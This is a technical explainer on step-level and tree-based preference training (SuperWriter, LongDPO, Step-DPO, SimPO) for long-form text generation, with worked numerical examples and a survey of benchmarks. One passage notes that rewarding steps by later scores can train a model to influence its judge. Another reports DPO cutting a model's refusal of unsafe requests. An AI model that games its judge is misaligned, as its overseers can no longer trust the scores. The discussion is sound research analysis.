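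Before any preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B learns the three stages by imitating GPT-4o. GPT-4o responds to 4,000 writing requests, using 30 to 40 calls per text. It discusses and criticises a plan, then produces an outline of up to 20 paragraphs with a word count for each. It makes notes before writing each paragraph, then reviews and rewrites the paragraphs one by one. Wu and colleagues split the record of each text into its three stages, partly because some complete records exceed 100,000 tokens, and fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting 12,000 examples. The trained model needs three calls per text.

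For preference training, this model writes five plans for each request, four drafts from each plan and three revisions of each draft, which makes 60 finished texts. The judge, QwQ-32B, scores only the finished texts, not the plans or unrevised drafts. It rates each text from 0 to 10 on six criteria. Relevance, coherence and clarity always apply, and the judge picks three more to suit the request, such as creativity for a story. Wu and colleagues average the results of three scoring runs for each text.

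Wu and colleagues call this procedure Monte Carlo tree search, but it lacks the selection rule that a tree search normally uses to trade off exploring and exploiting. The model writes all 85 plans, drafts and revisions regardless of how good the earlier ones look. Unlike LongDPO, SuperWriter does use Monte Carlo estimation, since it estimates the value of a plan or draft by averaging the scores of random continuations.

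### From 60 scores to six pairs

The 60 texts are ranked by score, and each receives a reward that depends only on its rank:

| Rank among the 60 texts | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | +2 |
| 11 to 20 | +1 |
| 21 to 40 | 0 |
| 41 to 50 | −1 |
| 51 to 60 | −2 |

A draft's reward is the average score of its three revisions, and a plan's reward is the average reward of its four drafts. Each plan's reward is therefore the average score of 12 finished texts.

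The following table shows invented rewards for the bus report. Each entry under a draft is the average for its three revisions.

| Plan | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Plan's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.67 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.33 | −1.67 | −1.00 |

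The method takes two pairs at each stage:

- **Plans:** the best plan is preferred to each of the two worst, so A beats D and A beats E.
- **Drafts:** within each of the two best plans, the best draft is preferred to the worst. Draft 1 beats draft 4 under plan A, and draft 2 beats draft 4 under plan B.
- **Revisions:** for each of those two winning drafts, the revision with the highest score is preferred to the one with the lowest. This comparison uses the judge's original scores, because several revisions may have the same reward.

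Averaging stops one lucky text from deciding how a plan ranks. The revisions of plan D's first draft could have rewards of +2, 0 and 0, which would put one of them among the ten best texts. Plan D would still rank below plan A because most of its other texts scored badly.

Basing rewards on ranks gives every request the same range of rewards, even if the judge marks stories more generously than reports. But ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. The text ranked 10 gets the same reward as the top text, however far apart their scores are, and a higher reward than the text ranked 11, even if those two scores differ by only 0.01. If all 60 texts are about equally good, ten of them still get +2 and ten get −2, and the resulting preferences are mostly noise.

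### Results and ablations

SuperWriter's final model averages 8.51 out of 10 on WritingBench. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scores 8.55, and the best other model of similar size to SuperWriter scores 8.49. A 7-billion-parameter critic model assigns the benchmark's scores, and Wu and colleagues caution that particular words or sentences may fool it. SuperWriter does worse on meeting length requirements, scoring 6.3 compared with 7.5 for the Qwen model it started from. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the GPT-4o examples, which tend to be long even when the request calls for a short text.

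They also compared the model with seven others on about 200 real requests. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of texts twice, in both orders, and a tie counted as half a win. SuperWriter did far better than the models of similar size and was competitive with the larger ones. The paper's conclusion gives a win rate of over 98% against leading open models, which is hard to reconcile with those results against the larger ones. Human annotators also preferred SuperWriter to the strongest model of similar size, though by a smaller margin because they declared more ties.

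These results describe the whole system. The ablation on WritingBench separates its parts:

| Model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.43 | |
| Fine-tuned on the final texts only | 8.21 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned on all three stages | 8.47 | 0.26 |
| With preference training from the tree | 8.51 | 0.04 |

Preference training from the tree contributes less than 4% of the total improvement. Most of the rest comes from imitating GPT-4o's texts, and a smaller part from planning and revising. Wu and colleagues do not report how much the score varies between training runs, so the 0.04 gain from preference training could be chance. The benchmark may also leave little room for improvement, since no model in their comparison scores above 8.55. The ablation has no model trained with whole-response DPO, so we cannot tell from it whether passing scores back to plans and drafts works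 better than comparing finished texts.

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) published *SuperWriter* in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July. Their abstract still presents the ablations as evidence that the preference training is effective, but a gain of 0.04 is weak support.

### Outlines at book length

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) tested SuperWriter's planning method on longer texts. The study compared seven ways of prompting one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to extract an outline from an existing text and write a new text from that outline. SuperWriter's method scored 6.83 out of 10 for single chapters, the highest of the seven, but 5.89 for whole books. Asking for the text without an outline scored 5.72 for chapters and 6.22 for books.

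This is weak evidence that the method's advantage disappears at book length. Each score is an average over three texts, and the same model wrote and judged them. Song also left out the revision stage and did not use the trained SuperWriter model, so the result doesn't measure the effect of its preference training.

Song had the judge rate the outlines separately from the texts written from them, and the two rankings of the seven methods agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.45 to 0.58. If good-looking outlines often lead to mediocre texts, it makes sense to score plans by the finished texts they lead to, as the tree does, instead of judging them directly. However, the correlation is very uncertain with only seven methods and so few texts.

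### Advantage functions and Q-functions

Jia and colleagues examine when step rewards based on rollouts lead the model to the same texts as a reward for the finished text.

Let $\mu$ be the model that writes the continuations. The Q-function $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the expected final score if step $a$ follows prefix $s$ and $\mu$ writes the rest. The value $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected score if $\mu$ also chooses the next step. The advantage is the difference:

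$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

It measures how much better step $a$ is than what $\mu$ would write on average at that point.

Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same optimal model as rewarding the outcome, whichever model $\mu$ supplies the continuations. For a text with a single final score, the reason is simple. Adding a step to a prefix produces the next prefix, so $Q^\mu(s_t,a_t) = V^\mu(s_{t+1})$. When the advantages of all $T$ steps are added up, the intermediate values cancel:

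$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = R(y) - V^\mu(x)$$

Here $R(y)$ is the score of the finished text, and $V^\mu(x)$ depends only on the request $x$, so the sum of the advantages ranks complete texts exactly as their final scores do.

Rewarding steps by their Q-values leaves the intermediate values in the sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q^\mu(s_t,a_t) = R(y) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} V^\mu(s_t)$$

The model then receives extra reward for passing through prefixes from which $\mu$ tends to do well, even if another route leads to a better text. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which the best model by this measure falls short of the true optimum by at least a third of the maximum score.

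For example, suppose the bus report has only two steps and a final score between 0 and 1. If it opens with the lively account of the depot, it scores 0.6 however it continues. If it opens with the table of buses, it scores 0.9 when the model uses the figures and 0.1 when it ignores them. The current model uses them only one time in eight, so the table's value is 0.2. The model chooses each opening half the time, so the value of the request is 0.4.

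| Report | Final score | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, any continuation | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Table, figures used | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Table, figures ignored | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The sum of Q-values favours the depot, while the sum of advantages favours the table with its figures used, which is the best report.

For two siblings $a$ and $b$ with the same prefix, the distinction disappears:

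$$A^\mu(s,a) - A^\mu(s,b) = Q^\mu(s,a) - Q^\mu(s,b)$$

The term $V^\mu(s)$ is the same for both siblings and cancels, much as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation of DPO. Preference pairs between siblings are therefore the same whether a method ranks steps by average final score or by advantage. This holds for the pairs in SuperWriter and those of Xie and colleagues, so the problem with Q-functions does not affect their labels.

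However, ranking siblings correctly for the current model does not guarantee that one round of training finds the best text. In the example, the depot has a value of 0.6 and the table only 0.2, because the current model rarely uses the table's figures. If training on the second step taught the model to use them three times in four, the table's value would rise to 0.7 and the preference would reverse.

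Xie and colleagues allow for such reversals by building new trees with the updated model, whereas SuperWriter collects its pairs only once. It also takes draft pairs only from the two best plans, so the model may get no training in how to carry out a promising plan that was poorly executed. Wu and colleagues list the lack of repeated sampling as a limitation and attribute it to the resources needed to generate and score long texts.

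### Cost and noise

Even a text of moderate length requires considerable computation. The following estimates for the 4,000-word bus report exclude plans, notes, the judge's reasoning, and LongDPO's consistency checks and rewriting. They assume one pass down LongDPO's tree.

| | LongDPO | SuperWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Words the model writes | 16,000 | 320,000 |
| Words the judge reads | 34,000 | 720,000 |
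| Preference pairs | 3 | 6 |

SuperWriter's model writes about ten times as much text per preference pair as LongDPO's. It trains on about a tenth of that text, compared with half for LongDPO.

In return, averaging removes some of the noise. Suppose the plan, the draft and the revision each account for a third of the variance in final scores, with the judge's random errors included in the revision's share. Under the earlier normal assumption, one finished text per plan would rank two random plans correctly 70% of the time. Averaging over four drafts with three revisions each raises this to 83%. But if plans account for only a tenth as much variance as drafts or revisions do, the figure falls to 66%. SuperWriter compares the best plan with the two worst, which makes its labels more reliable than labels for random pairs.

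Smaller steps would make this approach require much more computation. Consider two versions of part two of the bus report, with six parts still to come, and suppose that the parts are independent and equally variable. Even with a perfect judge, the model would need to finish the report 18 times from each version to rank the two correctly 83% of the time. Those continuations would total 54,000 words per version, whereas a judge that rates part two directly needs none.

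SuperWriter keeps the amount of computation manageable by using large steps, but this brings back the problem of credit assignment within each step. Its draft pairs compare two complete reports written from the same plan, so, like the pairs in whole-response DPO, they don't show which parts of a report made it better or worse.

Averaging also cannot remove a bias that the judge applies to all 60 texts. If QwQ-32B favours longer texts, plans with higher word counts will earn higher rewards.

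### Credit for later effects

The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that final scores include a step's effects on later steps. If the judge notices an omission in the finished reports, such as the cost of replacing batteries, the plan that caused it also gets a lower reward.

Passing later scores back to earlier steps also weakens the safety argument for process supervision, which depends on later scores not affecting an earlier step's reward. If a sentence in part two makes the judge lenient about part eight, that version of part two gets a higher average score, and training reinforces it. Although the feedback applies to individual steps, training still rewards the model for influencing the judge, just as outcome supervision does.

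## The step-level DPO loss

A finished tree gives LongDPO up to four stepwise preference pairs, and Ping and colleagues train the model on them with DPO. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the steps already written, $s_w$ the chosen next step and $s_l$ the rejected one. The prefix is $x$ and $c$ together, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x,c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x,c)}\right)\right]$$

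This is the standard DPO loss with the prefix in place of the prompt and a single step in place of the response.

### The same loss on shortened texts

Suppose we cut both texts off after the step in question. For the second block of the bus report, the chosen text is then the first block followed by candidate B, and the rejected text is the same first block followed by candidate C. Ordinary DPO on these two shortened texts gives exactly the same loss. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so the implicit reward of the chosen text $y_w = (c, s_w)$ splits in two:

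$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x,c)}$$

The rejected text has the same first term, which cancels when DPO subtracts one reward from the other. The two losses are equal for every setting of the model's parameters, so their gradients are equal too. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses this second form of the loss for two partial solutions that differ only in the last step.

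Step-level DPO therefore changes which texts the loss compares, but not the loss itself. Developers can use ordinary DPO software and mix step-level and whole-response pairs in one training run, as Ping and colleagues do with whole-response pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Developers need to leave out the end-of-text token unless the step ends the text. Otherwise the loss would include a token that the model never generated.

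### A worked example

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen step by 2 and lowered that of the rejected step by 1, relative to the reference model. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.3)$, or about 0.43, down from 0.50.

Now compare two complete bus reports of three blocks each. The judge preferred A, but B has the better second block. Suppose that the model has already learned, from other pairs, to favour good blocks and avoid weak ones:

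| Block | Log-ratio in A (chosen) | Log-ratio in B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | +1.5 | +1.0 |

The margin is 0.05, the loss is 0.67 and the weight is 0.49, all close to their values at the start of training. The next update raises the probability of A's weak second block and lowers that of B's good one. Stepwise pairs with correct labels would have a margin of 0.3 at each of the first two blocks, and each update would favour the better block.

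A margin of 0.3 corresponds to a judge who would choose $s_w$ over $s_l$ only 57% of the time. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios differ by 3, so the model's odds of writing $s_w$ instead of $s_l$ are already about 20 times those of the reference model. A small $\beta$ therefore allows a large change in the model for a weak preference. Because each pair usually has a single verdict, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the length of training and the effect of other pairs have to limit the change.

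### What the loss optimises

Suppose a hidden reward $r(x,c,s)$ explains the labels, as in the Bradley-Terry model. With enough data, step-level DPO then leads to

$$\pi^*(s \mid x,c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x,c)\; e^{\,r(x,c,s)/\beta}$$

at every prefix. Nothing in this formula refers to the rest of the text, so later consequences count only if the label includes them. SuperWriter's averages of final scores include them, but LongDPO's ratings of single blocks do not.

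With the right labels, the loss has a clear interpretation in reinforcement learning. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, showed that per-step DPO can amount to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, state the conditions. The reference model must write the prefixes and both candidate steps, and the preferences must follow the advantage $A$, which is how much a step raises the expected final score. The best model for the DPO loss is then also the best model for

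$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(s_i \mid x, c_i)\; e^{\,A(x,c_i,s_i)/\beta}\right]$$

This objective trains the model to imitate its own earlier texts, with more weight on the steps that helped. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step that raises the expected score by 0.2 gets a weight of 7.4, and one that lowers it by 0.2 gets 0.14. The equivalence requires a judge who prefers the better step more often when the difference in their advantages is larger. If the judge always preferred the better step, the labels would show the order of the advantages but not their size.

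Even perfect advantage labels don't make one round of step-level DPO equal to whole-response DPO. Under the best model for a final score $R(y)$, the probability of a step depends on a different quantity:

$$W(x,c,s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta} \mid x,c,s\big]$$

$W$ gives extra weight to the best continuations, because the trained model will also have learned to choose them. In the two-step bus report of the previous section, the depot always leads to a score of 0.6. The table leads to 0.9 one time in eight and to 0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is 0.60 for the depot and 0.69 for the table, so whole-response DPO with unlimited data would favour the table, while a label based on the average favours the depot. With $\beta = 1$, the table's $W$ drops to 0.24, because the stronger penalty keeps the model too close to its original behaviour,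 in which it usually ignores the figures.

### Prefixes from the search

The formula for the best model requires that a prefix occur in the data, but how often it occurs makes no difference. This helps little with long texts, because the model will almost never see a training prefix again and has to generalise from the ones it saw. The search selected those prefixes for quality. This also breaks one of the conditions given by Yu and colleagues, because the best of four blocks is not a typical sample from the reference model.

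Ping and colleagues describe the steps in the prefix as already learned. This is partly true, because the pairs from one tree include every block on the selected path as a chosen step. Together, the pairs push up the probability of the whole text, with a separate gradient weight for each block. But a few hundred updates do not make a model write a block as good as the best of four every time, so the prefixes it writes will still be worse than those in the training data.

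Methods for mathematics often choose error-free prefixes, because a solution that already contains an error seldom has a correct next step. In a report, a later part can still correct the number of buses or supply a missing table, and a model could learn to do so from pairs with flawed prefixes. Building new trees with the updated model, as Xie and colleagues did in mathematics, would produce some of these pairs.

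### Length bias

DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so long texts have more influence on the margin than short ones. Suppose the chosen report has 5,000 tokens and the rejected one 3,000, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The summed log-probabilities rise by 50 and 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin grows by 2, although the change has nothing to do with which report is better. When the rejected report is longer, the same change reduces the margin. If chosen texts are longer on average, training can lower the loss by making long texts more likely.

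A slight length imbalance in the preference data can be enough to make a model's answers much longer after DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. In the dialogue set, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected answers 75.7. In the summary set, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were on average twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ made them longer still.

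Their remedy is to add a length term to the margin:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1, so the pair has a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. At the same average length, models trained with this term and a small $\beta$ beat models trained with plain DPO and a large $\beta$ by close to 20% in win rate on dialogue and 15% on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. This value of $\alpha$ would not transfer to reports, because a chosen report that is 2,000 tokens longer would add 20 to the margin, and the pair would have practically no effect on training.

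*SimPO* takes averages instead of sums. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and reward a text by the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen text's reward must exceed the rejected text's. Averaging over tokens matters more here than in DPO, where the reference model sets every reward to zero at the start of training. Without a reference model or averaging, a long text starts with a much lower total log-probability because it has more tokens, and training would have to inflate its probability to raise its reward above a shorter text's. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, their models wrote longer and worse texts.

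On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that can correct win rates for length, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a corrected win rate of 21.5% with SimPO, 17.4% with the length term of Park and colleagues, and 15.1% with DPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 44.7% with SimPO and 40.3% with DPO, and the two methods produced answers of about the same length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also traces the problem to the loss, and reports that a correction made answers better and 10% to 40% shorter.

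Averaging over the whole of a shortened text works poorly because the average includes the prefix. If the two steps differ in length, the prefix does not cancel, since its total is divided by a different number of tokens in each text. Even when the lengths match and the prefix cancels, its tokens still count in the divisor and shrink the difference between the candidates. For a fourth block of 2,048 tokens, dividing by all 8,192 tokens reduces that difference to a quarter of what it would be for the block alone. A step-level version of SimPO should therefore average over the step only.

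LongDPO uses sums, but its cap on step length limits the length bias without any change to the loss. Two complete responses might be 1,500 and 8,000 tokens long, while two candidate blocks can differ by at most about 2,000. A candidate presumably stops before the cap only when it ends the text, so most pairs in the middle of a report consist of two blocks of exactly 2,048 tokens, and length has no effect on the margin. The bias can still be large when steps are defined by topic, since one version of the part on costs can be twice as long as another.

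Length still matters when one candidate ends the text and the other continues. If the judge prefers the fuller block, the pair trains the model to keep writing. LongDPO instructs its judge to ignore the requested length, so this can happen whether the user asked for 2,000 words or 6,000.

### Chosen text that becomes less likely

DPO often lowers its loss while making the chosen text less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO and found that the average log-probability of chosen responses fell along with that of rejected ones, even on test data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the lost probability shifts towards responses unlike either text in the pair.

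Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it even when training on a single prompt with two one-word answers. They did this with three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. At its lowest point, the average probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 0.21 to 0.96. In one case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes".

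A language model represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by how well that token's own vector aligns with it. Training on a preference pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, their shared part cancels, and the remainder may point towards a third token's vector, raising that token's score.

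In a made-up example, the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0, 1). Moving the hidden embedding three units in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 3 and raises "Yes" by 3. If the probabilities were 85%, 5% and 10%, they become about 30%, 0.1% and 70%. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 17 to about 340, which lowers the loss, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

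For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with what they call the CHES score. If $h^w_i$ and $h^l_j$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected text,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_i h^w_i,\; \sum_j h^l_j \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_i h^w_i \Big\|^2$$

Pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement, which can make a model less safe. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen text.

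*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to a different cause. In its experiments on 64 prompts, a single update on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of responses with similar meaning. When a model trains on many pairs, these side effects could add up and lower the probability of some chosen responses. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns a single update and the other concerns the lowest point over a whole training run. But Razin and colleagues show that displacement can occur without many pairs.

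Short steps help in two ways. Both sides of a stepwise pair share the same earlier text, so the loss doesn't directly lower the probability of good earlier passages in a rejected report. Similar lengths also help. If all the hidden embeddings were the same vector of length 1, the CHES score for a chosen text of $n$ tokens and a rejected text of $m$ would be $n(m-n)$, which is zero for equal lengths and large when the rejected text is much longer. But two candidates for the same part of the same report tend to resemble each other more than two separately written reports do, and similarity drives displacement. The one-word experiments show that short steps alone don't prevent displacement.

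A fall in the probability of a chosen block can be harmless, because any particular 1,500-word passage is extremely unlikely and the probability may move to others that are just as good. The fall is a problem if the probability moves to repetitive loops or off-topic text. Developers can't tell from the margin which has happened, so they need to track the log-probabilities of chosen steps separately and read what the model writes.

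### Step-DPO and its successors in mathematics

The step-level loss comes from mathematical reasoning, where several teams proposed versions of it in mid-2024. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known version, *Step-DPO*. They argued that most wrong solutions begin correctly, so rejecting a whole solution also penalises its correct opening steps. They had a model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. GPT-4 or a person then found the first wrong step in each, which became the rejected step. To get the chosen step, they had the model continue from the correct steps before the error until it reached the right answer, then took the first step of that continuation.

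Training on about 10,000 such pairs raised Qwen2-72B-Instruct's score from 69.4% to 70.8% on MATH and from 92.4% to 94.0% on GSM8K. The comparison with DPO used 5,000 pairs and started from models with only supervised fine-tuning. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% before preference training, 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. The corresponding scores for the 72-billion-parameter model were 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%.

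Lai and colleagues also compared reward margins on validation pairs. The margin stayed small under DPO and soon stopped growing, while Step-DPO produced a larger one. Ping and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect step-level training to work for long texts. This is weak evidence, because the margin measures how far the model separates the two texts in a pair, and DPO can widen it while making both texts less likely. The modest difference in accuracy, 0.8 to 1.6 points, is better evidence.

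Lai and colleagues also tried using GPT-4's corrections of the wrong steps as the chosen steps. The 7-billion-parameter model then reached 55.1%, compared with 55.8% when the chosen steps were its own. They explain that the model gives GPT-4's wording a very low probability that is hard to raise. LongDPO's rewrites of weak steps fall somewhere between these two cases, since the model writes them itself but using the judge's advice.

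Other methods kept the loss but obtained the labels differently. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, had a model propose ten next steps at a time, rate them itself and keep the best five. Steps on the path the search selected became the chosen steps, and their siblings in the search tree became the rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, accuracy on question answering, fact checking and arithmetic rose by 4.3% on average and by up to 9.7%. The trained models did about as well without search as the original models did with it, and searching took more than 50 times as long per answer.

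*Step-level Value Preference Optimization* labels siblings by the results of a tree search, and also trains the model to predict those results. One term in its loss ties the DPO margin to the predicted difference in value, so the model learns how much better one step is than another. The trained model scored 2.1 points above DeepSeekMath-Instruct, an earlier model built on the same base, on MATH and 16.2 points above it on a set of university science problems, but 2.0 points below it on GSM8K. The two models were trained on very different data, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the loss.

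In Setlur and colleagues' preference pairs, the rejected response is a solution cut off at its "first pit", the step after which the model can be expected to fail. Adding these pairs improved results as much as using eight times as many synthetic problems with correct solutions, whereas standard DPO barely improved with more problems.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO is closer to a way of building data than to a new loss, which the equivalence with shortened texts confirms. Their own method does change the update. It compares complete solutions, but multiplies the gradient of each step by a weight based on the step's reward $r_i$. In the chosen solution the weight is proportional to $e^{\gamma r_i}$, which favours good steps, and in the rejected solution to $e^{-\gamma r_i}$, which favours bad ones. The weights in each solution add up to 1. The team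 also tested the older methods again, with these results on MATH:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Step-DPO gained about 1 point on three models and lost 0.8 on the fourth. DPO's collapse on Qwen2-7B-SFT is harder to interpret, because Lai and colleagues found a small gain for DPO on the same model. They set $\beta$ to 0.4 for models of this size, while the preference training in *Full-Step-DPO* used 0.05. If the DPO baseline also used 0.05, the model could drift much further from its starting point. Step-level pairs may be more robust, but the table doesn't compare them with DPO at its best settings.

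The reweighting in *Full-Step-DPO* is mild. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, so the worst step in a rejected solution has at most 1.65 times the weight of the best. Because the weights add up to 1, the update is also an average over steps instead of a sum, much as SimPO averages over tokens. Xu, Mao and colleagues say that their method reduces to ordinary DPO when $\gamma$ is 0, but it would still average over steps where DPO sums. Some of the gain over DPO may therefore come from removing the influence of length. The step rewards seem to contribute as well, since accuracy fell when $\gamma$ was too low or too high. Those rewards come from a model trained only on outcomes, with every step of a solution counted as correct if the final answer is right.

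Several variants are designed to recover information that a plain preference pair discards. *CPL* (2024) adds advantage estimates to the loss, so that a pair with a large gap counts differently from a near tie. *TPO* (2024) ranks many branches of a tree at once and adjusts each step's reward according to its similarity to the competing step. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Step-DPO is one stage of a longer pipeline, and a reward model, rather than GPT-4, labels the steps using at least eight sampled completions per step.

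Yu and colleagues concentrate on a single step per solution. They estimate the advantage of every step from four completions, then generate a better and a worse continuation from the step with the highest advantage. The two solutions share everything up to that step, so the shared part cancels, but the loss covers everything that follows. On MATH this raised accuracy from 82.4% with ordinary DPO to 86.8%, and on GSM8K from 86.1% to 88.5%, averaged over three training runs. Preparing the data took 1.8 times as long. For a set of very long problems they grouped several steps into one and scored 7 points above DPO. Their equivalence with advantage-weighted learning covers only pairs that differ in one step, whereas they trained on full continuations.

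A step in these experiments is usually a line or two of working. LongDPO's blocks of up to 2,048 tokens are longer than a typical complete solution to a school problem, so its loss cannot isolate a wrong figure the way Step-DPO isolates a wrong line.

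## Length and quality compared with whole-response DPO

Ping and colleagues found that LongDPO scored higher than whole-response DPO on both length and quality, with the largest gains on requests for 4,000 words or more. However, the test contains only 12 requests of that length, and most of LongDPO's lead disappears without the judge's critiques.

### The length score and the quality score

LongBench-Write is a set of 120 writing requests that Bai and colleagues collected to test their LongWriter models. Half are in English and half in Chinese, and each one names a word count. If $l$ is the requested length and $l'$ the length of the text, the length score is

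$$S_l = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \max\big(0,\; 1 - (l'/l - 1)/3\big) & \text{if } l' > l \\ 100 \cdot \max\big(0,\; 1 - (l/l' - 1)/2\big) & \text{if } l' \le l \end{cases}$$

If the council asks for a 4,000-word bus report, a report of exactly that length scores 100. One of 3,000 words scores 83, one of 2,000 scores 50, and anything below 1,334 scores 0. A report of 5,000 words scores 92, one of 8,000 scores 67, and one of 16,000 scores 0. Bai and colleagues penalise short texts more because they consider them the more serious failure. Some requests set a minimum instead of a target, but the formula still deducts points for exceeding it.

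GPT-4o gives each text a whole-number mark from 1 to 5 on six criteria: relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. It is instructed to be as strict as possible and to ignore the requested length. The quality score is the average of the six marks, converted to a scale up to 100. The published figures fit a conversion in which a mark of 1 becomes 0 and a mark of 5 becomes 100, so a quality score of 85 would mean an average mark of 4.4. Several of the six criteria are also among the seven principles that LongDPO's judge uses in training, although that judge is a different model.

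Ping and colleagues used only the 60 English requests. Of these, 17 are for texts of fewer than 500 words, 20 for 500 to 2,000, 11 for 2,000 to 4,000, and 12 for 4,000 or more.

### LongGenBench

*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models follow detailed instructions when writing texts of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Each text consists of many similar parts, such as a diary entry for every week of the year or a description of every floor of a skyscraper. A request includes five instructions about single parts, one about a range of parts, and one about parts at regular intervals. For the skyscraper, the instructions might be to put a gym on floor 34, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from floor 20.

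The benchmark has three measures:

- **Completion rate:** the share of the required parts that the model writes.
- **STIC-1:** the share of instructions it follows, counting only those that concern parts it wrote. The abbreviation stands for specific task instruction completion.
- **STIC-2:** the share of all instructions it follows, including those for parts it never reached.

Suppose a model is asked to describe a 100-floor building with a gym on floor 34 and a law firm on floor 54. It describes the gym correctly but stops at floor 50. Its completion rate is 50%. On these two instructions, its STIC-1 is 100% and its STIC-2 is 50%. In practice, STIC-2 is close to the product of the other two measures. None of the three measures prose quality.

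### How the two training runs differ

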